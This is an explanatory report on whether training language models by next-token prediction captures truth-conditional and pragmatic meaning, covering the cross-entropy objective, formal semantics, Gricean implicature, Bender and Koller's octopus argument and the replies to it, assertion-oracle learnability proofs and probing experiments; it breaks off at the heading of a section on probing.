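# Whether next-token prediction captures truth-conditional and pragmatic meaning

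## What next-token prediction optimises and what linguists mean by meaning

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it by next-token prediction, adjusting it to give high probability to each token (a word or a fragment of a word) in a very large body of writing, given the tokens before it. Researchers have long disputed whether this training teaches models anything about what sentences mean. This report covers two kinds of meaning that linguists study separately. Truth-conditional meaning concerns the circumstances in which a sentence is true. Pragmatic meaning concerns what a speaker conveys by uttering the sentence on some occasion, which is often more than the words state.

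The question is hard because the training signal contains only text, while the truth of "It is raining in Lagos" depends on the weather there. Text still carries some information about that weather, because the people who write about rain in Lagos have mostly observed it. Researchers disagree about how much a learner can recover about the world from such text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus, that text alone could not teach meaning at all, and proofs and experiments on both sides have followed. The question also matters in practice because models state plausible falsehoods with confidence. A failure to capture meaning fully may explain this, or statistics, grading and later training may explain it better.

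Four questions are easily confused: what the training objective rewards, what an ideal predictor would encode, what actual networks learn, and what a deployed model outputs when asked a question. Only the first has a short, exact answer.

### The objective

Claude Shannon studied the prediction of text in his work on the statistics of language around 1950, and the modern objective descends from his. For every token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 (in natural logarithms) and 0.01 costs 4.6. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. For a document x of n tokens from the text distribution p, Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write the loss of a model q as

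L(q) = −E[ (1/n) · Σᵢ log q(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

where E is the average over documents. In practice nobody has p itself, and developers minimise the sum of the same penalties over a finite corpus, the form that appears in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026).

Cao and Vempala show in two short steps what minimises this quantity. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole document, so the sum of logarithms is simply log q(x). Adding and subtracting log p(x) then gives

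n · L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the text is, regardless of the model. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible predictor therefore has the same distribution as the text.

Suppose that in the training text the words "The capital of Australia is" are followed by "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. A predictor that gives Canberra the probability c has an expected penalty of −0.7 log c − 0.3 log(1 − c). Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.7/c = 0.3/(1 − c), so the penalty is lowest at c = 0.7, where it is 0.61. A predictor that gives the correct answer, Canberra, a probability of 0.99 has a higher expected penalty, 1.39, because 30% of the time the text has "Sydney", for which the penalty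 is 4.6. If the two names were swapped in the corpus, the best predictor would give Sydney 0.7, because the best prediction depends on how often each name follows those words, not on which name is correct. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) compares the loss to the one for classifying images, where training pulls the predicted probabilities towards a "ground truth". In next-token prediction, the ground truth is whatever token comes next in the document, whether or not the sentence is true.

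The figures of 70 and 30, though, are averages over every document in which those five words occur, and a model conditions on far more than five words. The split may be 99 to 1 after a page of an atlas and 1 to 99 after a comic sketch in which a contestant gets every answer wrong, so an ideal predictor would give different probabilities in the two places. A toy calculation in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) quantifies this incentive. The answers in its artificial text are correct with probability ρ and random otherwise. A model that has memorised the correct answers achieves a lower loss if it also has access to which kind of text it is processing. As the number of possible answers grows, the gap approaches −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ), which is 0.61 per answer for ρ = 0.7. The objective can thus reward a model for distinguishing reliable passages from unreliable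 ones, but it does not reward a preference for the reliable ones.

Any network that someone could build will also differ from an ideal copy of the text distribution. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising the loss over recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one token at a time) yields a model whose output no program of limited size can reliably tell from the training text when it examines k tokens at a time. The model's size grows only polynomially with k, but its running time may grow exponentially. They give the example of a document that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". An author can write this easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a predictor that works from left to right has to factor the number, which is intractable for large numbers, as far as anyone knows. The proof also guarantees only that the output resembles the training text.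 If the training documents contain only correct derivations, the model's derivations will mostly be correct, but if they contain a common mistake, the model will repeat it at about the same rate.

### Base models and assistants

A base model has had only this training. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", it may well continue with a second quiz question, since lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text. Millière and Buckner (2024) write in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that models at this stage have "no intrinsic preference for truthful, useful, or inoffensive language".

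Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's responses to the same prompt by criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Developers then fit a second program, the reward model, to those rankings so that it can score any response numerically. Finally, they adjust the language model towards responses that score well. This changes the training target, so nothing now holds the probability of "Canberra" at 0.7. If raters mark "Sydney" down, the probability of "Canberra" should rise towards 1. The reward still depends on what raters preferred, though, and raters can miss mistakes. A finished assistant's conversation reflects both kinds of training, so it is not evidence of what prediction alone teaches.

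Two terms for the failures of such systems will recur. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model produces, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital. Calibration is agreement between the probability a model gives to its answers and how often those answers are right: of all the answers to which a calibrated model gives 0.7, about 70% are correct. A perfect copy of the text distribution need not be calibrated in this sense. If each of a hundred popular misconceptions filled 70% of the text on its subject, the perfect copy would give a probability of 0.7 to a hundred wrong answers. (How real models fare is a matter for measurement.)

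### Truth conditions

Formal semanticists base their definition of meaning on the observation that a person can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true, but not without some idea of what would make it true. In 1892, Gottlob Frege distinguished what an expression stands for from how the expression presents it. For example, "the capital of Australia" and "the seat of the Australian parliament" describe the same city in different ways. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for a formal language piece by piece, so that the definition gives a truth condition for every sentence ("Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white). Around 1970, Richard Montague applied the same method to fragments of English.

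A common modern version starts with a set of possible worlds, each a way things could be, and identifies the meaning of a sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) uses the example of John, who could have zero to three cats. "John has at least two cats" denotes the set containing the two-cat world and the three-cat world. An even smaller model, with two athletes, Ann and Ben, and three worlds, is enough. In this model, "some" means "at least one", as it does in logic.

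| Sentence | World 1: neither smokes | World 2: only Ann smokes | World 3: both smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some athletes smoke | false | true | true |
| All athletes smoke | false | false | true |
| Not all athletes smoke | true | true | false |

The rows follow from the parts of the sentences. "Athletes" denotes the set of Ann and Ben. "Smoke" denotes the empty set in the first world, the set of Ann alone in the second, and the set of Ann and Ben in the third. A sentence with "all" is true when the noun's set lies inside the verb's set, and a sentence with "some" is true when the two sets overlap. "Not" swaps true and false. Deriving a sentence's truth conditions from its parts in this way is called composition. Since the rules can apply to their own results, a finite vocabulary is enough to give truth conditions to an unlimited number of sentences, including ones nobody has uttered.

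One sentence entails another when the second is true in every world where the first is true, so entailment is a relation between sets of worlds. "All athletes smoke" is true only in world 3 and "Some athletes smoke" is true in worlds 2 and 3, so the first entails the second but not the reverse. (This assumes that there are some athletes. Where there are none, logicians count the "all" sentence as true and the "some" sentence as false.) A full theory covers every possible structure, not just the three in the table, which makes entailment far more demanding than the table suggests. *Limits for learning with Language Models* (Asher, Bhar and colleagues, 2023) points out that sentences true in the same structures have the same entailments, and vice versa. The full set of a sentence's entailments therefore fixes its truth-conditional meaning, which is why several of the proofs about language models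 concern entailment rather than the world itself.

Knowing what a sentence means doesn't tell anyone whether it is true. A child may understand "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and believe it, although the capital is Canberra. So the truth or falsity of a model's output is, on its own, weak evidence about whether the model captures meaning.

In the same framework, Merrill and colleagues treat a writer's beliefs as a world w and suppose that the writer produces a text z with probability p(z | w). The training data contain texts from many writers but not w, so a model's target is the average of p(z | w) over all the beliefs that writers might hold. A semi-legendary Viking is more likely to write "We swung our swords" than someone reviewing a coffee maker on Reddit, but the corpus contains only the sentence. On this picture, the people who wrote "Sydney" may all have been sincerely writing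 from a different w.

### What speakers convey beyond the sentence

The table does not distinguish between worlds 2 and 3 for "Some athletes smoke", but hearers usually conclude that not all athletes smoke, which leaves only world 2. The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He coined the word "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond what the sentence literally says.

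Grice treats conversation as a joint activity with a purpose. Under his cooperative principle, each participant should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage of the talk. He divides the maxims under this principle into four groups. Speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be brief and orderly while avoiding obscurity and ambiguity (Manner). Grice did not give the maxims equal weight. He found the maxim against giving more information than required disputable. He also remarked that the maxim against saying what one believes to be false may not belong on the list, because the other maxims apply only on the assumption that speakers respect it.

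Implicatures arise when a hearer asks how a remark could be cooperative. A man whose car has stopped tells a passer-by that he is out of petrol, and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The reply would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought that the garage might be open and have petrol to sell, so the passer-by implicates that it might. Maxims can also conflict. Someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less informative than the question requires, and the best explanation is that the speaker lacks the evidence to be more specific, so he implicates that he does not know the town. In Grice's most famous case, a teacher recommends a candidate for a philosophy job in a letter that praises only his English and his attendance. Although the teacher never states it, the reader infers that he thinks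 the candidate is no good at philosophy.

The inference from "some" to "not all" is a scalar implicature. The words form a scale of strength, and a speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have been more informative, at no extra cost, by saying so. The speaker did not, and presumably knows the facts, so not all of them do. Each step needs a premise about the speaker, and when the premise fails so does the inference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, one character asks whether the other knows if all athletes smoke, and the reply "Some athletes smoke" suggests only that she does not know. A speaker can also take the implicature back without contradiction, by adding "Indeed, all do". Grice counted this cancellability as a mark of the whole class, and he held that an implicature attaches to the saying of a sentence, so that the sentence can be true and the implicature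 false. To work one out, a hearer needs the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and a good deal of background knowledge, and must be able to assume that the speaker has all of these too. (Merrill and colleagues turn a slimmed-down version of the maxims into a formula for a speaker.)

"Ann stopped smoking" presupposes, or takes for granted, that Ann smoked. So do "Ann didn't stop smoking", "Did Ann stop smoking?" and "If Ann stopped smoking, her doctor will be pleased". Linguists call this persistence "projection" and use it to distinguish presuppositions from ordinary entailments. "Ann stopped smoking" also entails that she does not smoke now, but "Ann didn't stop smoking" does not. Expressions that trigger presuppositions are common in ordinary prose and include "know", "before", "the" with a noun, and sentences of the form "It was Ann who left". The Stanford Encyclopedia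 of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) compares the three kinds of inference much as follows; the examples about Ann and the athletes are new.

| Inference | Example | Survives "not" and questions? | Can the speaker take it back after a plain assertion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "All athletes smoke", so some do | no | no |
| Presupposition | "Ann stopped smoking", so she once smoked | yes | no |
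| Implicature | "Some athletes smoke", so not all do | no | yes |

Presuppositions typically survive inside a larger sentence but sometimes disappear, as in "Ann didn't stop smoking, because she never started". Much of the literature since the 1970s has tried to predict when they disappear.

An older tradition explained presupposition through truth conditions. On that view, if Ann never smoked, "Ann stopped smoking" is neither true nor false. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker instead treated presupposition as something speakers do. In *Common Ground* (2002), he says that to presuppose something is to take it for granted, or act as if one did, as background that the participants share. He calls this background the common ground. In the simplest case it is common belief, which means that everyone believes the thing, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Information can be shared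 without being common ground. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other knows. If she had sent a single message to both, her visit would have become common ground.

Stalnaker also uses possible worlds to represent common ground. His context set contains the worlds in which everything presupposed so far is true, and an accepted assertion removes the worlds in which it is false. If a conversation about Ann and Ben starts with all three worlds open, "Some athletes smoke" removes world 1, and the implicature removes world 3 if the hearer draws it. This representation is useful but limited, because a set of worlds alone does not distinguish a promise to mow the lawn from an assertion that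 one will mow it, or common ground from information that two people merely happen to share.

Speakers can also add to the common ground by presupposing what is not yet in it. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will miss a meeting because "I have to pick up my sister at the airport". Bob did not know that she had a sister, but he accepts it without objecting. Linguists call this accommodation. A stranger who reads only the transcript can learn about the sister in the same way, but the transcript may not show which meeting Alice meant or whether missing it mattered.

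### Words and their company

Another tradition grew up alongside truth-conditional semantics and looked for meaning in patterns of use within text. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in the 1950s that one could infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. J. R. Firth gave it its slogan in 1957: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Next-token prediction in effect applies this hypothesis on a very large scale.

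Millière and Buckner describe how engineers put this idea into practice. From the 1970s, researchers in information retrieval represented words and documents as vectors, which are lists of numbers that locate them in a space of many dimensions. From 2000, researchers trained small neural networks to predict a word's neighbours from the word, or the word from its neighbours, and the networks learned the vectors through this training. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions, so "age" is close to "epoch" and far from "coffee". The vectors also captured relations such as gender and tense, though the networks were given no explicit information about either. In Word2Vec, a 2013 system, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was near "queen", and "walking" minus "walked" plus "swam" was near "swimming".

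The shortcomings were just as clear. Each word had a single vector, so "bank" had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a business that lends money. People represented a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards word order, so "a law book" and "a book law" came out the same. Composition, which formal semantics explains best, was missing altogether.

Antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts, since people describe soup, days and water as either. A procedure that places words by their neighbours therefore tends to put the two close together, roughly where it would put synonyms. Yet "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" cannot both be true of the same bowl at the same moment. The closeness of two words shows that they belong to the same subject and fit the same grammatical slot, but it doesn't show whether a sentence with one word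 entails or contradicts the same sentence with the other.

The deep networks that replaced word vectors, especially the transformer, removed the first two defects. The transformer, introduced in 2017, lets every token draw on the tokens before it. "Bank" now receives a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan", and word order affects the prediction. Learning to predict whole passages also helps a model distinguish antonyms. "The soup was cold, so she" tends to continue with reheating, while "The soup was hot, so she" tends to continue with waiting or blowing on the spoon, so a model that distinguishes the two has a lower loss.

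## The 2020 argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, and the 2021 proof

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form (the text itself) cannot learn meaning, even in principle. A predictor that tells hot soup from cold by what people do next has learned something about temperature from text alone, but they think no amount of such learning is enough for meaning.

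Bender and Koller start by defining meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across or bring about. The relation is a set of pairs that each match an expression with an intent. To understand an utterance is to find the intent that goes with it. Intents usually concern things outside language, such as a door that the speaker wants open. Conventional meaning, which stays constant across all uses of an expression, comes between the words and the intent. Interpreting it also requires something outside the text, such as the objects people see and handle, or the models of formal semantics. The definition therefore involves both truth-conditional and pragmatic meaning.

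The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. Text contains only the expressions, with no usable evidence of what lies on the other side of the relation.
3. A learner that observes only one side of a relation cannot recover the relation.
4. Next-token prediction gives a model only text, so it cannot teach the model meaning.

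A thought experiment about an octopus illustrates this. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages in English over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows nothing of life on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts B off and answers A in B's place. Then A builds a coconut catapult, sends instructions for it and asks what B thinks. In another scenario, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks for advice. Bender and Koller expect A to realize in these cases that B is not answering, because the octopus has no experience of coconuts or bears and can only give vague replies that usually fit.

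Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, points out that Bender and Koller start from the premise that the octopus lacks meaning and conclude that it would fail. Many readers instead took the story as a test for language models, in which failure would show a lack of meaning. The argument requires only that some situation would expose the octopus, and the bear is just a suggested example. It also differs from John Searle's Chinese room, though people often confuse the two. Searle held that a machine following rules would not think even if it behaved exactly like a person, whereas Bender and Koller hold that a system trained on form would eventually behave differently because its training left something out.

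Programming languages offer a clearer case, since a program's meaning is what it does when it runs. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never shown a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. They say the model must fail if asked for the output of a sample program, because nothing in the code explains how to execute it. They also gave GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, the prompt "Three plus five equals". It got the sum wrong, and they wrote that such problems were probably beyond any pure language model.

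### Early replies

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, replied in a blog post in October 2020. According to Luohan Academy's 2023 profile, *Chris Potts*, he saw no reason to think that language models could not achieve understanding. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) cites him for the expectation that text favours true statements. If writers mostly follow Grice's maxim of Quality, a sentence will appear more often where it is true. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" tells readers that two descriptions refer to the same animal, and they can use that information even if they have never met the cat. Potts accepts that intents and cats are not in the text, but rejects the second step of the argument, that the text holds no usable evidence of them.

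Michael makes the same reply for code. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code gives the expected result. A line in a test may begin `assertEquals(f(x),` and continue with the value that the function f should return for x. Since most tests on GitHub pass, predicting the next token after that comma mostly requires working out f(x). Bender and Koller had already conceded that a learner might get Java's meaning from unit tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them, which they counted as partial grounding. Michael doubts that the learner needs this equipment, because it encounters the tests anyway while predicting text. He also points to subtler clues. For example, programs almost always index an array with a number that falls inside it, which constrains what the arithmetic leading up to that number can mean.

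He also disputes the third step, from "not observed" to "not learnable". Statisticians routinely estimate variables they never observe. In a hidden Markov model, a sequence of unseen states produces the observations, and a learner can often recover the states from the observations alone, except for which state is which. The learner has to assume the right type of model, which Michael admits is a strong assumption. He imagines an octopus that has worked out from text where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those six words stands for. It comes ashore and A shows it an example of each. It can then pick out lavender, though nobody has shown it anything lavender. Michael concludes that the octopus learned the word partly underwater and partly on land. Bender herself said in the conference discussion that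 a "toe hold" combined with the structure of text could take a learner a long way.

If so, the dispute is about how large the toehold must be. Michael still concedes much to Bender and Koller. A learner that only observes may mistake a habit of programmers for a rule of Java, and may need to intervene to tell them apart. A model that completes factual sentences correctly may have stored facts, claims that encyclopedias commonly make, or what American schools teach. These overlap heavily, and nothing in the training distinguishes the facts from the rest. For the same reason, he thinks false completions are weak evidence of missing semantics. "Pigs fly" may well be more common in print than "pigs walk", so a good predictor will sometimes assign a higher probability to the falsehood, whatever it has learned about pigs.

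In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) challenge the definition in the first step by denying that understanding is one thing. When a person carrying a heavy load calls out "door!", a listener might be able to use the word correctly in sentences, point to the right object, or realise that the person wants help. Each of these is a kind of understanding. If understanding consisted only of recovering intents, a scripted program that books restaurant tables by sorting replies into a few categories of intent would understand language better than a model with near-human reading comprehension, which they find absurd. They agree that a model trained on text could not recognise a bear, but they see no reason why an octopus that had spent twenty years on the transatlantic internet cable could not give sensible advice about one.

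Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, add that the octopus test settles little either way. People can fail imitation tests too, so failure does not show a lack of understanding, and nobody has proved that there must be a situation in which the octopus fails.

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic was wrong. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried their arithmetic prompts on GPT-3 in 2020 and it answered correctly, and researchers have since trained even small transformers to add integers. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, attributes the mistake to a missing premise about the learner. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of messages, so a learner with no preference among them would get nowhere, but one that prefers simple theories can do better. For example, the rule for addition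 is simpler than a long list of sums. Guerzhoy compares such a learner to early astronomers, who predicted the motions of the heavenly bodies without understanding what caused them. The arithmetic results count against what Bender and Koller said text-trained models could do, but not against their definition of meaning, under which a system could add perfectly without understanding why anyone wants the sum.

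### A perfect supply of assertions

Unit tests contain some evidence about meaning, and William Merrill and his co-authors studied mathematically whether it is enough. They supposed that a learner could have any number of assertions, all of them reliable, and asked what it could recover. (Merrill is also the first author of the 2022 paper on ideal language models.)

Their basic notion is the value of an expression in context. A context κ is the pair of strings to the left and right of an expression e, and ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context. Strings that make no sense in a context have a special null value. In a language of integer sums, for example, "2+6" has the value 8 when "+4" follows it, while a lone "+" in the same position has the null value.

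A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it makes sense. The language of sums has this property, because "2+6" is 8 in every sum that contains it. Python lacks it, because the value of x in `x = 2; x + 6` depends on the assignment before it, and another program can assign x a different value. The condition is strict, since it excludes any language with expressions like local variables or pronouns.

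The assertion oracle is an idealised unit test. It is a function that takes two expressions and a context and returns

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

It returns 1 for "4" and "2+2". It shows only whether two expressions have the same value, not what that value is. Real corpora provide less information, because they contain only the tests that somebody happened to write, and some of those are wrong.

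What the learner has to achieve is emulation, which involves two programs. The first, μ, may query the oracle as often as it likes, provided it eventually stops, and turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, has no access to the oracle. It receives two representations and a context and must decide whether the expressions have the same value there:

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1.

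Roughly, μ stands for a trained language model and δ for a researcher who inspects its internal representations. The same two programs must work for every language in a given class, because the learner has no advance information about which language it will get.

Emulation is a weaker requirement than Bender and Koller's. A system can emulate the language of sums by treating "4" and "2+2" alike, without connecting either to four actual things. Merrill and colleagues accept that, if meaning is a link to objects or situations in the world, a system without grounding lacks it by definition. They test the stronger claim that such a system could not even learn to treat equivalent expressions alike. In another respect, though, emulation is a stricter standard than anyone applies to people, because it allows no errors.

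### Why transparent languages are learnable

For strongly transparent languages the answer is yes, and the proof is a short program. To represent an expression e, the program goes through all possible strings, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. For each string, it queries the oracle on whether the string has the same value as e with no surrounding context. It stops at the first match and returns that string's position in the ordering.

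In the language of sums, the first match for "2+2", "1+3" and "0+4" is "4", so all three get the position of "4" in the list. No one-character expression matches "7+5", so it gets the position of "12". The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches e itself. The second program only has to check whether two numbers are equal. They are equal exactly when the two expressions have the same value standing alone, and strong transparency guarantees that such expressions also have the same value in every context where they both make sense.

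The method extends to other relations, including entailment, if the oracle reports on those relations instead. One number per expression is not enough for this, because entailment can hold in only one direction, so the program records how each expression relates to every string up to its own place in the list. The later of any two expressions will therefore have an entry for the earlier one.

The proof's procedure does not resemble how a network learns or could learn. With an alphabet of ten digits and a plus sign, representing the number 9999999999 takes about 26 billion queries. The theorem still shows that assertions contain enough information to determine which expressions are equivalent, which is more than the octopus argument seemed to allow.

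### The hidden number

Once the value of an expression can depend on context, emulation can become impossible. Merrill and colleagues show this with a family of tiny languages based on Python. Each program in them looks like one of these two:

```
def leq() -> bool:
    return 5 < M
print(leq())

def leq() -> bool:
    return 5 < M
print(True)
```

The 5 can be any whole number n, which varies from program to program. M is fixed within a language but differs between languages in the family. M can also be infinite, in which case leq() is true in every program. The learner has all this information except the value of M, and must represent "leq()" and "True" so that the second program can determine, for any n, whether they have the same value.

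Suppose some program μ could do it. When μ runs on the language in which M is infinite, it makes a finite number of queries, each on whether leq() and True are equal for a particular n, and the answer is always yes. Say the largest n it tries is 1,000. When μ runs on the language in which M is 1,001, every answer is again yes, because every number it tries is below 1,001. It must therefore produce the same representations for both languages. But the correct answers differ for n = 1,001, since 1,001 < M is true when M is infinite and false when M is 1,001. The second program gets identical inputs for the two languages, so it must be wrong about one of them, however powerful it is. More queries do not help, because whatever the largest n is, there is a language in the family with M one higher.

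The authors compare M to a cryptographic key. Anyone who knows M can run every program in the language, and not knowing it is the only obstacle. They conclude that assertions do not always give a system enough information to emulate understanding, even with unlimited computing power and a perfect oracle.

The proof depends heavily on letting M be infinite and on requiring the learner to be perfect. If M had to be finite, the learner could find it by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until leq() stopped being true. Limiting the size of the programs helps even more, as the authors note. If no program contains an n above a million, a learner can halve the range of candidates with each query and finish after about twenty. And a learner that found leq() true for every number up to 1,000, then guessed that it is always true, would make no mistakes on any program in that range. The difficulty is the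 old problem of induction, that no finite run of observations establishes a claim about all numbers. A human programmer with only the same tests could not solve it either, and a body and senses would help only if they revealed M. So the proof shows a real limit on learning from assertions, but the limit does not distinguish language models from people very well.

### Tests on artificial languages and on English

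In 2023, Wu, Merrill and colleagues tested whether real networks come close to these theoretical learners in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They built a transparent language out of T (true), F (false), "and", "or", "not" and brackets. The training text was about 819 million strings such as (T∧F)=(F∨F), whose two sides always have the same truth value. Neither side was ever a bare T or F, so the text never stated a value outright.

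The researchers trained two networks of about 87 million parameters each. One used GPT-2's design and learned by next-token prediction. The other followed RoBERTa, a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The researchers then froze the networks and trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal representations of two sentences and predicts whether the sentences have the same value. They tried a simple probe and one that could weigh all the tokens in a sentence. They also tested the networks without a probe, by comparing the probabilities of T and F in a slot where the correct answer depends on the value of a new sentence.

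A second language had the same strings but different rules for evaluating them. In it, (¬T) also reverses every T inside the expression it is joined to, so the value of T depends on its context. The sentence ((¬T)∨(T∧T)) is true in ordinary logic, but here the last two T's become false, which makes the whole sentence false. Guessing would score 50% throughout, and untrained networks scored about that.

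| Network and test | Transparent language | Context-dependent language |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Next-token, weighing probe | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| Next-token, direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Masked, simple probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Masked, weighing probe | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Masked, direct test | 95.4% | 50.4% |

The results in the left-hand column are a fairly direct answer to "Three plus five equals", because networks trained only on form learned to work out the values of sentences they had never seen. But this depended on unusually regular training text. For every string a=b, Wu and colleagues also included b=a, a=a and b=b. When they left out strings like a=a, the simple probe on the next-token network fell to chance. When they left out only the reversed strings, it scored 92.7%. Ordinary English text that contains "Corgis are the cutest dogs" won't necessarily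 contain "Corgis are Corgis", and the study did not test whether a small share of such sentences would be enough.

Context dependence clearly hurt performance. The next-token network stayed well above chance on average, but its results became erratic, and one of the five runs with the weighing probe ended near 50%. This drop reflects the ordinary difficulty of learning a harder rule, not the impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns a family of languages for which no finite evidence can determine which one is in use. Wu and colleagues used one language with simple rules, and under the 2021 definitions some program can always emulate a single language whose values are computable.

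For English, the researchers studied referential opacity, which philosophers have discussed for decades. In a referentially opaque context, swapping two names for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. For example, Lois Lane believes that Superman is a hero, and Superman is Clark Kent, but it does not follow that she believes Clark Kent is a hero. Wu and colleagues prove that a compositional language with such contexts cannot be strongly transparent. If each part had a fixed value, and those values determined the value of the whole, then swapping parts of equal value could never change the value of the whole.

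They then took pairs such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", keeping only those that the model under test could itself match up, and put them into sentences. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" should count as equivalent, because "speak" is a transparent verb. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" should not, because "want" is opaque and she may know Gagarin only as a neighbour. Probes on the largest versions of GPT-2 and BERT, with 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters, scored 100%, but a probe could do that by spotting verbs like "want". The researchers therefore joined two clauses, so that every sentence contained both kinds of verb and the right answer depended on which clause contained the swap. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT. GPT-2's probe labelled most pairs equivalent, and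 got 85.3% of the equivalent pairs right but only 15.5% of the others. Comparing the two sentences' representations directly, without a probe, showed no reliable difference in similarity between opaque and transparent verbs.

This evidence covers two models, from 2018 and 2019, and what one kind of probe could find in them. The masked network in the table is a reason for caution, because the simple probe scored 50.1% on a language whose sentences that network could evaluate correctly 95.4% of the time. Wu and colleagues also say that untrained people would probably call many of the opaque pairs equivalent too.

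### What the proof leaves open about English

English fails strong transparency, so the constructive proof does not cover it. The impossibility proof may not cover it either, because some languages that fail strong transparency are still easy to emulate. A finite one, for example, can be memorised. Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version of their Python programs, using "it" to refer to an unstated number, but they state that they prove nothing about natural language.

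The largest gap in their framework is that it leaves out the world, since the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text. That suits a closed program, which has no user and no outside data, but not a sentence like "It is raining in Lagos." Two identical weather reports, one written on a wet day and one on a dry day, would have to get the same value, although one is true and the other false. The main theorems do not involve truth conditions in the sense of formal semantics. The authors suspect that adding the world would only make the learner's task harder, since an assertion oracle gives the learner no access to it, but they leave the proof to future work.

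An appendix offers two preliminary ways to bring in possible worlds. In one, a single hypothetical author is unsure which world is actual and asserts only what holds in all the worlds that remain open. The appendix states that both theorems carry over, but it relies on a mistaken step. Suppose the author doesn't know whether Ann smokes. Neither "Ann smokes" nor "Ann does not smoke" holds in all the open worlds, so the appendix's definition gives them the same value. But they have different truth values in every world, and the oracle reports them as unequal. Because the definition and the oracle disagree about whether the sentences are equivalent, the claim that the theorems carry over to this case is unproven.

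The other assumes a large corpus by many authors with different beliefs, and counts two sentences as equal if any author would treat them as equal. Suppose there are two authors, and in one version both believe that neither Ann nor Ben smokes. In another version, the first author's beliefs are the same, but the second believes that Ben smokes. The first author treats "Ann smokes" and "Ben smokes" as equally false in both versions, so the oracle returns the same answer, even though someone believes one of the sentences only in the second version. Even infinitely many assertions would not distinguish the two versions. The paper suggests that this may be the more natural model of the text that language models learn from, because that text combines sources that contradict one another.

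Text may also contain more than assertions. The oracle reports only whether two expressions agree, while real writers choose what is worth saying, and those choices carry information. Later theorems about speakers who follow Grice's maxims rely on this information. Merrill and colleagues mention other such sources of evidence as a possible extension, along with images and a looser, probabilistic standard of emulation that would allow occasional errors.

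## What training on prediction builds inside a network, findings since 2021

The 2021 proof describes what a perfect learner could recover from perfectly reliable assertions. Real networks learn imperfectly from text full of mistakes, so the proof leaves largely open what they learn in practice. Since 2021, studies have addressed this question by examining the networks' internals, mostly using small worlds whose facts the researchers know exactly.

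### Probing and intervention

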